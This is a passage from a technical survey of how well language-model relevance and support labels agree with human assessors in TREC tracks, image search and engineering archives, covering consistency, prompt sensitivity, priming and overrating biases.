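The highest κ in the task was 0.21. Writing a list of sub-topics was associated with a κ 0.04 or 0.05 higher for gpt-oss-120b at two of its three settings and for one of the two GPT-4.1 submissions, but with little change or a lower κ elsewhere. More reasoning did not reliably raise κ either. With only 22 requests, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

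GPT-5's result suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily match people better. NIST's *gpt_5-sub-narr* (2025) confirms that GPT-5 wrote its own sub-topics first, as gpt-oss-120b did in its best submission, but GPT-5's κ was half as high. One possible reason, which the published results don't test, is that GPT-5's list differed more from the official one, which people had reviewed and the assessors used.

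NIST's *Runs* (2025), a catalogue of everything submitted to the track, describes one entry that combined models by taking a majority vote over several sets of UMBRELA-style labels. That entry's κ was 0.18, lower than that of the best single model.

Some groups scored passages without asking a model for grades. Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi (2026), in *From Nuggets to Clusters*, tried five scoring methods that reused output from their answer-writing system, which extracts short facts called nuggets from passages and groups them by sub-topic. The best method, counting nuggets, had a κ of 0.13, slightly higher than GPT-5's. This makes some sense because the scale rewards breadth, and a passage with many distinct facts will often cover several sub-topics.

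The lowest scores came mostly from small models. In *Justification Retrieval with LLMs, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Labels*, Arampatzis, Perifanis and Arampatzis used models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. In four of their five submissions, they combined the model's output with a search engine's score and the word overlap between request and passage. Their κ values ranged from −0.01 to 0.05. They argue that low agreement is inherent in this kind of labelling and not a sign that a system has failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b reached 0.21 on the same 22 requests.

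Still, some of the disagreement probably comes from the task. The overview reports no agreement figure for two human assessors on these requests, so we don't know what κ a second person would have reached. If people agreed as poorly as they did in the study by Parry and colleagues, a κ of 0.21 would be respectable.

### What the "agreement fraction" counts

The overview highlights a different number, an "agreement fraction", which is between 0.30 and 0.34 for the best submissions. The published numbers are inconsistent with the natural reading of this fraction, which is that these submissions gave 30% to 34% of passages the same grade as the assessor.

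One way to check is to work backwards from κ. If the fraction were raw agreement, the formula for κ would give the chance agreement behind it:

chance agreement = (raw agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

One GPT-4.1 submission has a fraction of 0.21 and a κ of 0.19. If the fraction is the share of passages on which GPT-4.1 and the assessors gave the same grade, chance agreement is 0.02 / 0.81, or about 2.5%. But two labellers who use five grades in the same proportions agree by chance at least 20% of the time. For chance agreement to be as low as 2.5%, GPT-4.1 and the assessors would have had to use almost entirely different grades and still match on a fifth of the passages. The fraction is much more likely to measure something else.

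The official results for the submissions from Arampatzis and colleagues include separate figures for agreement, disagreement and ties, which were 0.25, 0.73 and 0.12 for one submission. This also suggests that the scores don't come from exact matching, which would produce no ties because two labels are either the same or different.

Ties make sense if the comparison is between pairs of passages. The assessor and the submission agree if both rank the same passage higher, disagree if they rank the two in opposite orders, and tie if one of them gives both passages the same grade. The overview calls the comparison "pairwise". This reading would also explain why two submissions have a fraction but no κ. Upadhyay and colleagues calculated κ only for submissions that used the 0 to 4 scale, but any scores can be used to rank two passages.

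Comparing pairs is therefore the best guess for how the fraction was calculated, but the overview does not define the fraction. The three parts also add up to about 1.1 instead of 1, so the calculation must involve something more.

Whatever the fraction counts, it is a poor guide to label quality. Four submissions from a group at Johns Hopkins University have a fraction of 0.32, the second highest. According to NIST's *jcru-ablR* (2025), one of them scored each document by how often an automatically written report cited it. That submission's κ was 0.01, no better than chance. The GPT-4.1 submission with a fraction of only 0.21 had the second-highest κ in the task.

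### Why more grades mean less agreement

Exact agreement and plain κ tend to fall as the number of grades rises, because more grades leave more room for small errors and both measures count a near miss as a full disagreement. Suppose people assign each grade from 0 to 4 to 20 passages. A model grades all the 4s correctly. For every other grade, it grades half of the passages correctly and the other half one step too high.

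| | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All five grades | 60% | 0.50 |
| Yes/no, with the cut between 1 and 2 | 90% | 0.78 |

Both rows use the same model, but with yes/no labels the only errors left are the ten passages that people graded 1 and the model graded 2. The other 30 no longer count as errors because both grades are on the same side of the cutoff.

The same thing happens when pairs of passages are compared. Among these 100 passages, people rank one passage above the other in about 4,000 pairs when they use five grades, but in only 2,400 when they use yes/no labels. The additional pairs are also the hardest to order, since many are only one grade apart.

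The 2025 scale makes small errors especially likely because the grade depends on a count. In one of the overview's examples, a passage on the history and business of sport covers "approximately four" sub-topics and has a label of 4. A labeller who decided that one of the four got only a brief mention would give it a 3. Exact agreement would count this as a full disagreement, even though the two labellers read the passage in nearly the same way.

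Plain κ treats all disagreements alike, which is a reason to publish a weighted measure alongside it, or at least a table of which grades the model confuses. A κ of 0.21 could come from a labeller that is often one grade out or from one that regularly mistakes useless passages for excellent ones, and the second would do far more damage.

### Podcast segments, judged again

Low agreement with official labels may also reflect errors in the labels themselves. Mansour and colleagues studied this using the TREC podcast collections of 2020 and 2021, in which a search system returns two-minute segments of automatically transcribed audio. These segments are harder to judge than ordinary text because the transcripts contain errors and a segment can start mid-sentence.

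GPT-4o and four open models with between about 8 and 22 billion parameters relabelled all 18,284 pairs of queries and segments. Before the main test, the researchers tried three prompts on a tenth of the pairs and kept the one that produced the labels closest to TREC's. In that prompt, they told the models to be strict. They also merged the top two grades, which TREC's assessors had not used consistently, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

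Even with the strict prompt, the serious disagreements were lopsided:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | 9,386 | 8,897 |
| TREC gave a 0, all five models gave a 2 or 3 | 234 (2.5%) | 1,014 (11.4%) |
| TREC gave a 2 or 3, models gave a 0 | 11 | 28 |

If the assessors were right, the models were far too generous in 2021. To check whether they were, the researchers randomly drew 22 of the 826 pairs on which the TREC label and the models' majority label were at opposite ends of the scale. As mentioned earlier, three search experts judged these 22 pairs independently after reading TREC's guidelines.

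The experts' agreement with the models' majority label (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, 0.77 and 0.86) was about as high as their agreement with one another. This made their strong disagreement with TREC inevitable, because the models' label and the TREC label for each pair were as far apart as the scale allows.

The result is good evidence that many of the 826 extreme mismatches were TREC's errors. The jump from 2.5% to 11.4% also suggests that something went wrong with the human labels in 2021, since the same models labelled both years with the same prompt. But the 826 pairs are only 4.5% of the collection. The experts did not judge smaller disagreements, such as a 1 against a 2, or pairs on which TREC and the models agreed.

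The experts may also have agreed with the models partly because both lacked the same context, if the experts worked from the transcript alone. TREC's assessors could listen to the audio and read the text before and after each segment, while the models had only text. The paper doesn't include whether the experts used the audio. The 2020 assessors had the audio too, yet they disagreed with the models much less often, which weakens this explanation.

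The models in this study are old, and a 2026 model might make fewer mistakes. But a better model can't raise agreement with labels that are wrong, so an accurate labeller would have scored poorly on the 2021 collection.

### Support labels

People and models often disagree on support labels, even though these seem easier to agree on than relevance labels. To judge support, the labeller only has to compare one sentence of an answer with one cited passage and doesn't have to guess what a searcher wanted.

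*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors, who either labelled from scratch or saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The study reports that GPT-4o's label and the human label matched exactly 56% of the time.

The 56% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because some of it would occur by chance. If both sides used the three grades equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, giving a κ of 0.34. If both sides gave "full support" to half of the pairs and each of the other grades to a quarter, chance agreement would be 37.5%, giving a κ of 0.30. Both κ values are illustrative, since the real one depends on how often each side used each grade.

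Labels from assessors who have seen the model's answer need separate treatment, because an assessor in a hurry may accept a doubtful label they would not have chosen themselves. High agreement could then mean either that the model labels well or that assessors defer to it, so only labels made without seeing the model's answer provide an independent test.

The definitions of support leave room for reasonable disagreement. In the 2025 track, full support means the passage backs everything in the sentence, and partial support means it backs only some of it. One example in the overview is an answer sentence saying that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that racial inequality remains a concern. The official label is partial support, but the cited passage mentions both Robinson's entry into baseball and soccer's struggle "to this day" with racism. A generous reader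 could take the remark about soccer as backing for the rest of the sentence and choose full support.

The overview also defines the lowest grade, "no support", too narrowly, as a passage that is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence. A passage that is on the right subject but supports nothing in the sentence fits neither this grade nor partial support, so two careful labellers could consistently grade it differently.

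In 2025, gpt-oss-120b and NIST's assessors both labelled answers to 17 requests. Upadhyay and colleagues report each system's weighted precision, which is the average score of its cited passages, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. These averages don't show how often the labels matched, but they show the direction of the disagreement. The model's average was at least as high as the assessors' for every system both scored. For one system, it was 0.80 against the assessors' 0.49. Random disagreement would have raised some scores and lowered others, so the model must have been more generous, the assessors stricter, or both.

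Comparing averages can't show whether the model's label or the human's was right. That requires a third, independent judge who doesn't know which label came from the model, and enough disputed pairs to cover more than the extreme cases.

### Images, and the problem with majority votes

The clearest comparison of a model with several people comes from image search. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) used 100 captions and 100 images as queries, collected the top ten results from several search models, and asked whether each caption fully described the image. For example, the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle" would not match an image of a person walking away from one.

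An expert, who was one of the paper's authors, and two volunteers each labelled the same 4,000 results from the collection. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the older GPT-4o labelled them too. The models received a query with its ten results and returned a label for each result.

| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Two annotators with each other | 0.64–0.68 |
| o3 with one annotator | 0.57–0.61 |
| o3 with the majority of the three | 0.65 |
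| GPT-4o with the majority of the three | 0.46 |

o3 seems to be as good as a person when measured against the majority vote, since its score of 0.65 is within the range for two annotators. It falls slightly short when measured against individual annotators. Beňová and colleagues treat the second comparison as the fair one, and a simple calculation supports this.

Suppose that half of the results are correct, and that each of three people independently labels 90% of them accurately. Two people give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

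0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, or κ = 0.64

The majority vote is right when at least two of the three are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Now add a model that is also right 90% of the time, which makes it exactly as good as each person. Its agreement with the majority is:

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88%, or κ = 0.76

The model is no better than any of the people, even though it scores 0.76 against their voted labels and they score only 0.64 against each other. Voting removes most individual mistakes from the reference labels, so the model loses points mainly for its own mistakes. When two people are compared, each also loses points for the other's mistakes.

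Under these simplified assumptions, a model that is right 84% of the time would have a κ of 0.64 with the majority and 0.54 with each person, which is roughly o3's position. Real annotators find the same images difficult, so their errors are not independent and the majority is less reliable than calculated here. A fair test compares everyone with the same kind of reference. For instance, the model and every person could each be compared with one other person, or with the majority of the people not being tested.

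In the same evaluation, GPT-4o did much worse than o3, mostly because it rejected correct results. It also failed to return a readable label for 7% to 14% of results, compared with 1% to 4% for o3. On the finer question of whether the subject, verb or object of a mismatched result was wrong, o3 agreed with people less closely (κ between 0.55 and 0.62).

### A second image collection

o3 matched human labels less closely on other images. Beňová and colleagues had o3 label another 6,562 pairs from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, for about 6 US dollars in total. The expert labelled 709 of them, drawn from 24 queries, without knowing which search model had returned each one.

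| | First collection, majority of three | COCO, one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| κ | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Precision for correct pairs | 88% | 83% |
| Recall for correct pairs | 80% | 65% |

The first two rows suggest that o3 did at least as well on COCO as on the first collection, but the last row shows that it missed about a third of the COCO pairs that the expert accepted. Both can be true because correct pairs were less common on COCO. The precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that they made up about 23% of the sample there, compared with about 56% in the first collection. A labeller that rejected every COCO pair would therefore have matched the expert about 77% of the time.

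For a test collection, the missed pairs matter more than the overall score, because a search system that returned a correct but unusual match would often get no credit for it. Schnabel and colleagues' filters for text passages carry the same risk if the first model rejects too many.

It isn't clear why o3 became stricter. On COCO, it received all the candidates for a query in one call, about 33 on average, compared with ten in the first test. The longer list may have led it to accept only the best matches, but the study did not vary the length. The expert may also have been more lenient than a group of annotators. The estimate of κ is rough because there were only 24 queries, and its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.76. Still, the result shows that checking a labeller on one collection is not enough to certify it for another, even for the same task.

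### Engineering drawings and documents

People need special training to judge many page images, but not to match a caption to a photograph, and they agree less about the page images. *BLUEPRINT* (Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for the archives of engineering organisations, which hold drawings, electrical schematics and written procedures, many of them poor scans. One test query is for the voltage monitor on a particular control unit, with revisions excluded. To judge a result, the labeller has to find the right identifiers on the drawing and work out whether it is an original or a revision.

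One domain expert and two trained raters labelled the top result from each system for 50 queries, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Mistral-7B labelled the same 295 results as a panel. Seefried and colleagues used a quadratically weighted κ, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1.

| Comparison | Weighted κ |
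|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 0.49–0.69 |
| Human consensus with the model panel | 0.31 (95% interval 0.19–0.42) |

Agreement between the panel and people was 0.35 for drawings and about 0.25 for the other categories, with wide intervals. Even the two people who agreed least with each other agreed more than the panel did with the human consensus, although being compared with a consensus favoured the panel. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Seefried and colleagues draw, which is that the panel's labels track the experts' well enough for large-scale use.

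The human labels are not a very reliable reference either. Fleiss' kappa across the three people was 0.399, which the paper calls substantial agreement, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. It is lower than the pairwise figures at least partly because it is unweighted and so gives no credit for near misses.

The gap between people and models may also be specific to this panel. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Mistral-7B are far smaller than GPT-5, and Mistral-7B can't process images, so it must have relied on extracted text. Seefried and colleagues don't report GPT-5's own agreement with people. For drawings, where much of the evidence is in title blocks, symbols and parts lists, one capable model that can process images might well do better than a panel in which two weaker models can outvote it.

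## Whether the same passage gets the same label twice

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, but they aren't needed to check whether a labeller is consistent. If it gives a passage a 2 in one run and a 1 in the next, at least one of the grades must be wrong.

A label can change when someone repeats exactly the same call, rewords the instructions, puts other passages in the call, or switches to another model. A labeller may be consistent under one of these conditions but not another, so each needs its own experiment.

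### Repeating the same call

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model gives a passage an 80% probability of "relevant" and a 20% probability of "not relevant". At temperature 1, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. At temperature 0 they should always agree, although tiny rounding differences on a provider's servers can still change the label when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

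The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common result:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common label / all runs)

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. The mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. The verdicts were stable on most questions and split almost evenly on a few. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

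Two single runs disagree more often than the flip rate. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, they disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. This was a hard test, though, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips come from the order rather than chance.

Other tests found less variation:

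- For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, gpt-oss-120b scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times, at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time.
- In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.99.
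- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna gave a different verdict on 11 of 82 items when it judged them again.

None of these tests used relevance labels, so they are only a rough guide to passage labels, but two findings probably carry over. In the ListQA test, each model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, because changes in individual scores largely cancelled out. The comparison of rubric judges also included Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On one dataset, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five passes, and every change was on an item with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. We should therefore expect most changes in relevance labels to affect borderline passages, such as those between a 1 and a 2.

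Running the labeller several times and taking the majority label removes much of this noise. In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Repeating runs this often greatly raises the cost of a method used mainly because it is cheap.

### Rewording the instructions

The 32 versions of the Bing prompt that Thomas and colleagues tested differed widely in κ, but they all came from one template. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared prompts written from the same guidelines by 15 published information retrieval researchers and 15 language models. Each person and model wrote one prompt for yes/no labels, one for grades from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After unusable prompts were dropped, 12 from people and 12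 from models remained for each task.

Three models, run at temperature 0, then used the prompts to judge passages from the TREC 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning tracks. The table gives average agreement with TREC's assessors, measured as κ for the first two tasks and as the share of pairs in the right order for the third. The standard deviation across prompts, calculated from the published variances, is in brackets.

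| Labeller | Prompts written by | Yes/no | Four grades | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.85 (under 0.03) |
| | People | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.37) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.26) |
| | People | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.27) |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.06) | 0.57 (0.12) |
| | People | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.27) |

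In these figures, agreement varies much more with wording for yes/no labels and pairs than for graded labels, at least with prompts that people wrote. The paper nonetheless describes graded labels as the most sensitive to wording. For the two small models, agreement on graded labels was so close to chance that it had little room to vary.

The human-written prompts look far less reliable than the model-written ones, but a handful of bad prompts could explain much of the difference. If two thirds of the human-written prompts for pairs had worked as well with GPT-4o as the model-written ones, and the rest had produced no agreement, the mean would be 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.40, close to the actual 0.58 and 0.37. In that case, testing a prompt on some labelled passages before using it would matter more than refining its wording.

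The "human–AI" comparison in the title is between prompts written by people and prompts written by AI. The study doesn't measure how much human assessors' labels change with the wording of their guidelines, so it can't show whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

Yagubyan also tried a second template with the same meaning on ten questions, running each version 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Taking a majority over repeated runs does not prevent this, because each wording can have its own stable answer.

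### Changing the other passages in the call

Labelling several passages in one call saves money, but it lets the passages affect each other's grades. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* describes the same problem in human assessors, who may consider a document very relevant until they see a better one, and then grade similar documents lower.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested models for this effect, which they call threshold priming. They took ten queries from the TREC 2019 collection and, for each, passages that people had graded 2. In each of 20 trials per query, the model labelled the same passages twice, once after a series of passages graded 3 and once after a series graded 0. Each call contained either four passages of each kind or eight of each kind. A third set-up, with four and then eight, gave broadly similar results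 for the two GPT models. The table gives the models' average grade for the passages that people had graded 2, calculated from the published results for each query.

| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

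GPT-4 gave grades 0.6 to 0.8 points lower after excellent passages than after useless ones. On the query about the life cycle of fleas, the gap reached 1.1 points. A few queries showed no effect or the opposite effect. With eight passages of each kind, the effect on Llama 2 70B reversed slightly.

These models are long out of date, and real batches rarely begin with eight passages of the same grade. But the effect found in the experiment could still distort a comparison of search systems. If each call contained the top results from one system, a good passage would get a lower grade among strong results than among weak ones, which would narrow the measured gap between the systems.

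In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving the model a personality would reduce priming. They tried ten personality prompts on 49 queries with GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, in eight set-ups per model. A highly agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight set-ups with both Llama models but in none with GPT-3.5. No personality reduced it in every set-up with all three models, and they did not test whether the labels became more accurate.

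Labelling one passage per call, as UMBRELA already does, avoids the problem entirely. For the image labels in the previous section, o3 instead received a query's whole list of candidates in each call.

Batches do have an advantage if the budget allows for repeated calls. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) used GPT-4o to rank passages for legal searches and scored the top ten with NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. Combining 15 calls instead of using one raised the score from 43.8% to 51.3% when each call covered several passages, but only from 44.9% to 46.8% when each covered one. A plausible reason is that a model given one passage at a time tends to repeat the same mistake, whereas batches produce more varied mistakes that partly cancel.

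### Switching to another model

Replacing the labeller with a newer model may change the labels even if the prompt stays the same. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the effect of the choice of labeller on a study's conclusions as largely unexplored.

Keller and colleagues found that the choice of labelling model explained 78% of the variation in agreement with people (κ) on the 2004 TREC collection when models had written the descriptions of the information need. Which model agreed best with people also depended on the collection. After adjusting for the prompts, Qwen3-30B's κ was 0.15 higher than gpt-oss-120b's on the 2004 collection but about 0.07 lower on the 2019 and 2020 ones.

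It is less clear whether models agree more with each other than with people. Keller and colleagues cite work by Fröbe and colleagues (2025) that found high agreement among models, and note that this may give a biased picture of relevance. In the empathy study, alpha was 0.80 between a GPT model and a Llama model, and notably lower between either kind of model and crowdworkers. But in Keller and colleagues' own experiment with bare queries, Fleiss' kappa among four models was 0.39 for 2019 and 0.43 for 2020, about the same as gpt-oss-120b's κ of 0.41 and 0.39 with people. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large gap. Yagubyan's two judges, both from OpenAI, chose the same winner on only 76% of questions (κ = 0.51).

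High agreement between models doesn't by itself show that their labels are right. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

### A labeller can be consistently wrong

Suppose two labellers give yes/no labels to 100 passages, 20 of which are on the topic but don't answer the query. The first labeller accepts those 20 in every run and gets the other 80 right. The second mislabels a random 10% of passages in each run.

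| | Repeats its mistakes | Makes random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in two runs | 100% | 82% |
| Correct in one run | 80% | 90% |
| Correct by majority of three runs | 80% | 97% |

The first labeller is perfectly consistent, yet it is the worse of the two, and repeating it doesn't help.

When two runs give a passage different yes/no labels, exactly one label is wrong, so the runs' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Luna changed 11 of 82 verdicts between runs, so its average error rate was at least 6.7%. The true rate could be much higher, because this calculation misses every error that both runs share.

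In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a judge as robust to swapping the order of two answers only if both of its verdicts are correct. The same rule would suit relevance labels wherever there are human labels to check them against.

### Thirty judgments of the same item

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) combined several of these tests. Five open models, from OLMo 3 7B to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, chose the better of two answers for 619 items from two datasets, LLMBar and LLMEval². Each model judged each item six times, in both answer orders under each of three versions of the criterion, giving 30 judgments per item across the five models.

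Under the standard criterion, the model had to choose the better or correct answer. Under the strict one, it had to reject any answer with a material error. Under the third, which the researchers called "evidence-first", the model only had to check the facts "internally" before choosing. Its whole reply was a single letter, so it quoted no evidence, and it was comparing answers rather than labelling passages. The experiment therefore does not test whether quoting evidence first improves relevance labels.

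Ba and colleagues did not report how often each change flipped a verdict. Instead, they used the judgments to estimate how risky it is to trust the panel's majority on each item. The risk is higher if the models' combined preference is close to even, if individual models are unsure or their confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the others, or if changing the conditions shifts the probabilities a lot. They convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1 and combine the three:

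risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

On one LLMEval² item, four of the five models chose the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, giving a risk score of 0.955. The score flagged the mistake, whereas the answer would have looked safe by a simple vote count.

The majority was wrong on 37% of all test items from LLMBar and 21% of those from LLMEval². In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong on 24% and 16%. Instability is thus a useful warning, but many stable decisions were wrong too. The figures are rough, because each of the five test samples had only 83 items from LLMBar and 40 from LLMEval².

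Models can all agree on a label and still be wrong. Ba and colleagues also analysed existing verdicts from 17 models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. On one item, all 17 models chose one answer and the person preferred the other. One person's preference is weak evidence that the models were wrong, but swapping the order of the answers also shifted the models' probabilities far more than on most items, which suggests that the unanimous verdict was fragile.

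The value of a panel of models depends on how many mistakes the models share. If five models each label 80% of passages correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five instead mislabel the same 15 of every 100 passages, and each makes its other five mistakes independently, the majority is right only 85% of the time. The panel is then unanimous on about 78 of the 100 passages and wrong on 15 of those, or 19%, which is almost the error rate of a single model. People who reviewed only the passages on which the models disagreed would miss all 15.

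## Systematic errors in model labels

Suppose people judge 50 of 100 passages relevant and a labeller gets 20 wrong. If its errors are random, it wrongly accepts about ten and wrongly rejects about ten, so it still marks about 50 as relevant. If it is lenient, all 20 errors may be wrong acceptances, in which case it marks 70 as relevant. This tendency to err in one direction is a bias, and labelling more passages doesn't reduce it.

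A model can be biased even when it marks as many passages relevant as human judges do. For example, it might wrongly accept ten passages because they contain the query's words, and wrongly reject ten that give the answer in other words. The total would still match the human total, but the labels would favour search systems that match words. To find such a bias, researchers change one feature of a passage, keep the rest the same, and check whether the label changes.

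### Overrating

A labeller overrates a passage when it gives a higher label than human assessors do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured this in four small open models on the TREC 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt. On the 0-to-3 grading scale, the models overrated 45% to 67% of passages and underrated 5% to 12%. Their labels were 0.5 to 0.9 grades too high on average. Most errors were mild. Passages that assessors graded 0 often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

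With yes/no labels, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. These shares make the models look more lenient than they are, because people had rejected 73% of the 2019 passages (grades 0 and 1), which gave a labeller almost three chances to overrate for every chance to underrate. The last two columns of the table below correct for this, using the TREC label counts that Upadhyay and colleagues list.

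| Model (2019 passages) | Overrated, share of all | Underrated, share of all | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 4% | 52% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 11% | 26% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 7% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 6% | 28% | 23% |

Gemma is lenient by any measure. Mistral and Qwen accept irrelevant passages and reject relevant ones at similar rates, while Llama is more likely to reject a relevant passage than to accept an irrelevant one. Results for the 2020 passages are similar. All four models still mark more passages as relevant than people do, because there are many irrelevant passages and even a moderate error rate on them produces many wrong acceptances.

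The inflated labels had high confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. On the four grades, average confidence for wrongly accepted passages ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 and was never more than 0.04 below the average for correctly accepted ones. Repeated runs would therefore rarely expose these mistakes.

The study also had models compare two passages of different quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose one passage each time. The models chose the better passage both times in 50% to 61% of pairs and the worse one both times in 4% to 10%. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. These reversals are better evidence of an order effect than of overrating, because a model that favours whichever passage comes first would produce them too. The study instead counts them as ties and treats them as overrating of the worse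 passage. The models' confidence did not help identify these pairs either, since in about three quarters of them the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 both times.

UMBRELA's original model, GPT-4o, is much stronger than these four, but its labels lean the same way. Arabzadeh and Clarke give the totals for the 2019 to 2021 Deep Learning tracks:

| Grade | People | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
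| 0 (not relevant) | 17,276 | 14,961 |
| 3 (perfectly relevant) | 2,429 | 3,063 |

UMBRELA gave 13% fewer 0s than people and 26% more 3s. (Arabzadeh and Clarke print 17,376 for the human 0s, but the yearly counts add up to 17,276. The 3,063 may also be a slip, since it is exactly the number of passages that people graded 1 in 2021, though this could be a coincidence.)

A model's label can be higher than the human label because the human made a mistake. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) examined passages from the 2019 collection that a reasoning model had accepted and people had rejected, and found that most of these disagreements were errors by the human annotators. The same may not be true of the four small models, whose prompt asks for a score without any reasoning.

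### Why "not relevant" is the safer label

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* tested nine models on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. People marked 33% of these passages as relevant. A basic prompt asked for only a number, and another asked for an explanation first and the grade on the last line. The table gives results for the five strongest models, with the basic prompt before the arrow and the explanation prompt after it.

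| Model | Marked relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Not relevant" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% → 50% | 49% → 58% | 92% → 91% |
| Command-R+ | 84% → 70% | 39% → 45% | 98% → 93% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% → 59% | 49% → 52% | 94% → 94% |
| GPT-4 | 53% → 31% | 56% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 32% → 38% | 69% → 65% | 84% → 87% |

Leniency explains part of the gap between the last two columns. A lenient model rejects only the clearest cases, and Command-R+ was correct on 98% of the few passages it rejected. But GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, accepted about as many passages as people did, and its "not relevant" labels were still more reliable than its "relevant" ones. The rest of the gap arises because irrelevant passages are more common. A labeller guessing at random would be correct on 67% of its "not relevant" labels and 33% of its "relevant" ones.

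The gap in accuracy between "relevant" and "not relevant" labels widens as relevant passages become rarer. GPT-4o's figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 15% of irrelevant passages and wrongly rejected about 33% of relevant ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 passages were relevant, it would accept about 67 relevant passages and 133 irrelevant ones. About a third of its "relevant" labels would then be right, compared with 96% of its "not relevant" labels. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a pool with so few relevant passages probably contains more irrelevant ones that are easy to reject.

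A model's "not relevant" labels can be reliable even when it rejects many of the relevant passages. In the same example, GPT-4o rejects 33 of the 100 relevant passages, and these are hard to find among the roughly 800 passages it rejects.

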